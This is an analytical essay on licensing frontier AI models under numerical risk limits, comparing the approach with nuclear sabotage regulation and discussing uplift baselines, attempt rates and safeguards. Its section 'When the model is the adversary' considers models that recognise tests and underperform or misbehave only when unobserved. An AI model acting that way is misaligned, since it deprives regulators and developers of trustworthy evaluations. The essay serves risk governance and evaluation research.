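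Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using different ones. European transport regulators have a comparable rule that a new system must be no riskier overall than the existing state of the art. Suppose an AI licence lets each new model add up to two in 100,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds, compared with the best model already available. Ten successive models could each comply and together raise the chance by 20 in 100,000. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, stops this drift but holds a developer responsible for help that attackers could now get elsewhere.

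An uplift limit measured against current models is the only one of the four limits that deals directly with attackers who switch to another model. Zhang cites an estimate that models whose parameters anyone can download and modify trail the best closed models by six months to a year. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) quoted an expert who thought Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses.

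Suppose a new model with safeguards gives attackers a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, while an older open model without safeguards gives them five in 100,000. Attackers who know this will use the open model, so refusing to license the new one does not reduce the risk. If the new model would instead give them ten in 100,000, refusing it reduces the risk until an open model catches up. With ten attempts a year and a six-month lag, the refusal lowers the chance of a successful attack by about 2.5 in 10,000. A refusal can send attackers to another tool, just as protecting one target sent them to the other in the example with two targets and one guard.

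**A capability limit with tested safeguards** is the easiest to check. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Earlier models never completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten.

One proposed rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero, which is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so this condition adds no protection. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs. One success may well be a sensible trigger, because it proves that the model can do the task, but the regulator should adopt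 that rule openly.

Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to the most advanced models could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. To bring this below $1 billion, restricted access would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They stress that their inputs are illustrative and call the percentage a target for auditors. The figure is still useful because an auditor could test it, for example by measuring how often false identities get through.

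However, good test results provide limited reassurance. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Who chooses the attempt rate

A developer can meet an absolute limit by estimating that few attacks will be attempted. In the first example, an applicant who claims 0.5 attempts a year falls below the limit by a factor of two. The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* contrasts the repeated outside inspections in nuclear power with AI companies' reliance on self-governance. Inspectors could check a model's capabilities, but they could not learn the number of future attackers from the developer's files.

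One remedy, again inferred from the two debates, is for the regulator to publish a single attempt rate for all applicants. If it adopted the mean of 3.7 attempts a year, the limit of one in 10,000 a year would become one in 37,000 per attempt. Developers would then have to prove only that they meet the per-attempt limit, which they can test. Everyone else could dispute the attempt rate once, in public, instead of in every application.

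Publishing an attempt rate would also reveal little to attackers, since it does not show which attack works best, but the intelligence used to estimate it might have to stay secret, as the NRC's does.

### Where AI misuse differs from nuclear sabotage

In both nuclear sabotage and AI misuse, attackers can watch the defences, intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about the attackers, and nobody has a record of the worst outcome. The regulator can also test an attacker's chance of success better than it can estimate the number of attackers.

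The clearest difference from nuclear sabotage is that low-severity AI misuse is common enough to count. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Only some of these crimes involved AI, but forecasters can test their fraud estimates against such counts, which they cannot do for attacks on reactors.

The counts are less informative about the catastrophes a licence would be meant to prevent. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, 73% of the added cyber damage comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, and most of these crimes are individually far from catastrophic. A regulator could use the counts to check whether AI attracts new attackers, but applying the answer to mass killing assumes that murderers respond to better tools as fraudsters do. Fraudsters repeat what makes money, while ideology may influence someone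 planning a massacre much more than a change in the odds of success.

A company that hosts its own model can also see people asking for dangerous help, whereas a nuclear plant owner rarely sees anyone who merely considers an attack. Blocked requests are a poor measure of serious attempts, since they include those from students, novelists and testers, but a change in their number after a new release could show whether the model attracts interest. The company can also withdraw access or strengthen its filters later. Zhang emphasises that a developer loses all these options once it publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can monitor or recall the copies. A regulator licensing an open model therefore cannot rely on correcting mistakes after release.

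Two more differences between reactors and AI affect a licence, though both are inferred from the reactor cases. First, the NRC argued that a terrorist's attack was too far removed from its licensing decision for the licence to count as a cause. An AI regulator would find this harder to argue, because the licensed product itself would help the attacker. Second, reactors run for decades, whereas AI changes quickly, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that this could make traditional licensing more difficult. SaferAI needed eight weeks to question experts about one cybercrime scenario, so a thorough estimate covering dozens of scenarios could be out of date before the regulator finished it.

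### When the model is the adversary

A model that pursues its own goals and can tell when it is being tested would create the same difficulty from inside the system. Unlike a pump, it could behave differently under inspection. Anterola and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts with biological tasks. The measured uplift rose from 1.82 to 1.97 times, just below the company's warning signal of 2, but the company then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The drop may be noise, because the samples were small, or the newer model may have recognised the trial and underperformed.

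Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is harmless, a 49% chance that it misbehaves in 1% of all tasks, and a 1% chance that it misbehaves only when nobody is testing it. The model then passes 1,000 tests without a fault. The regulator can practically rule out the 1% failure rate, since a model with that rate would pass all the tests only about once in 23,000 times. But the probability that the model misbehaves only when nobody is testing it rises from 1% to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind would never reduce it. This is like an attacker knowing something the defender does not, except that here the developer might learn more by examining the model's internal workings or by making its tests harder to recognise.

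The attempt rate also means something different for an AI model. Human attackers mostly decide separately, so their attempts can be counted as separate events. Copies of one model may share the same goals, and if one would act against its developer, perhaps all would in the same circumstances. The annual probability then depends mainly on whether this particular model has such goals, which cannot be inferred from the frequency of past attacks.

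SaferAI's researchers accept that loss of control is very different from nuclear accidents and are taking a more qualitative approach to it. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory and attaches no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them. A licence with a numerical limit on misuse would therefore need a separate rule for loss of control, or it would treat that risk as zero.

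### A disputed number or an unstated one

Supporters can defend quantification without showing that the numbers are accurate. SaferAI argues that explicit numbers let critics attack particular assumptions, which is how reactor assessments improved. Reviewers criticised WASH-1400 heavily, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators, and the Three Mile Island accident began with minor events. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases like "meaningful uplift" in current AI thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently.

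The June action against Anthropic shows how an unstated limit works. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government ordered the company to cut off foreign users after discovering that people could get past the safeguards of its Fable 5 model. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the concern vague, less significant than officials claimed and based on a misunderstanding. If officials had published their estimates of the number of attackers, the help the model gave them and the share who would get past its safeguards, Anthropic could have said which estimate was wrong. Outsiders could not judge who was right because neither side had to give a figure.

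The commenter on SaferAI's essay raised a good objection. They supported asking experts for their reasoning but doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates would be more accurate than asking for the total damage directly. Experts may agree on each narrow question and still think the overall answer absurd, and the calculation then hides their disagreement inside a structure the organisers chose. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead them to imagine different scenarios, but conceded that it had not compared the two methods. A regulator could ask both kinds of question and publish the difference between the results.

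Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think AI companies and their allies have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to elected representatives and regulators. Following Starr, they argue that technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the limit to others. That supports a public numerical limit, provided the companies do not choose it. In the forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) accepts that the uncertain risk is serious enough for precautions but would begin with physical chokepoints, because broad limits on access to models would reduce transparency and society's resilience. A regulator who agreed would refuse a licence only at a much higher estimated risk.

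A numerical limit can also imply more than the estimates behind it support. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises regulators to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. In the first example, a margin large enough to cover ten attempts a year would be a factor of ten. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using networks of linked probabilities to revise the estimates as evidence arrives. This suits phishing, where there is new evidence every week, but it would change the estimates little for a catastrophe that has never happened.

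The main American proposals would not state a probability. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic wants governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, the outside evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's draft bill, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), does quantify the harm, with figures close to those in California's SB 53. Under the bill, the developer could pay the evaluators if they remained independent. They would report dangerous findings to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

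A judge who asked only whether the model *could* cause that much harm would block almost any capable model, because there is always some chance that it could. To decide whether the risk was significant, the judge would need some idea of how many people might try to cause such harm. The department could supply a range of attempt rates and show whether the model would be too dangerous at all of them, and the developer could challenge the range with its own evidence.
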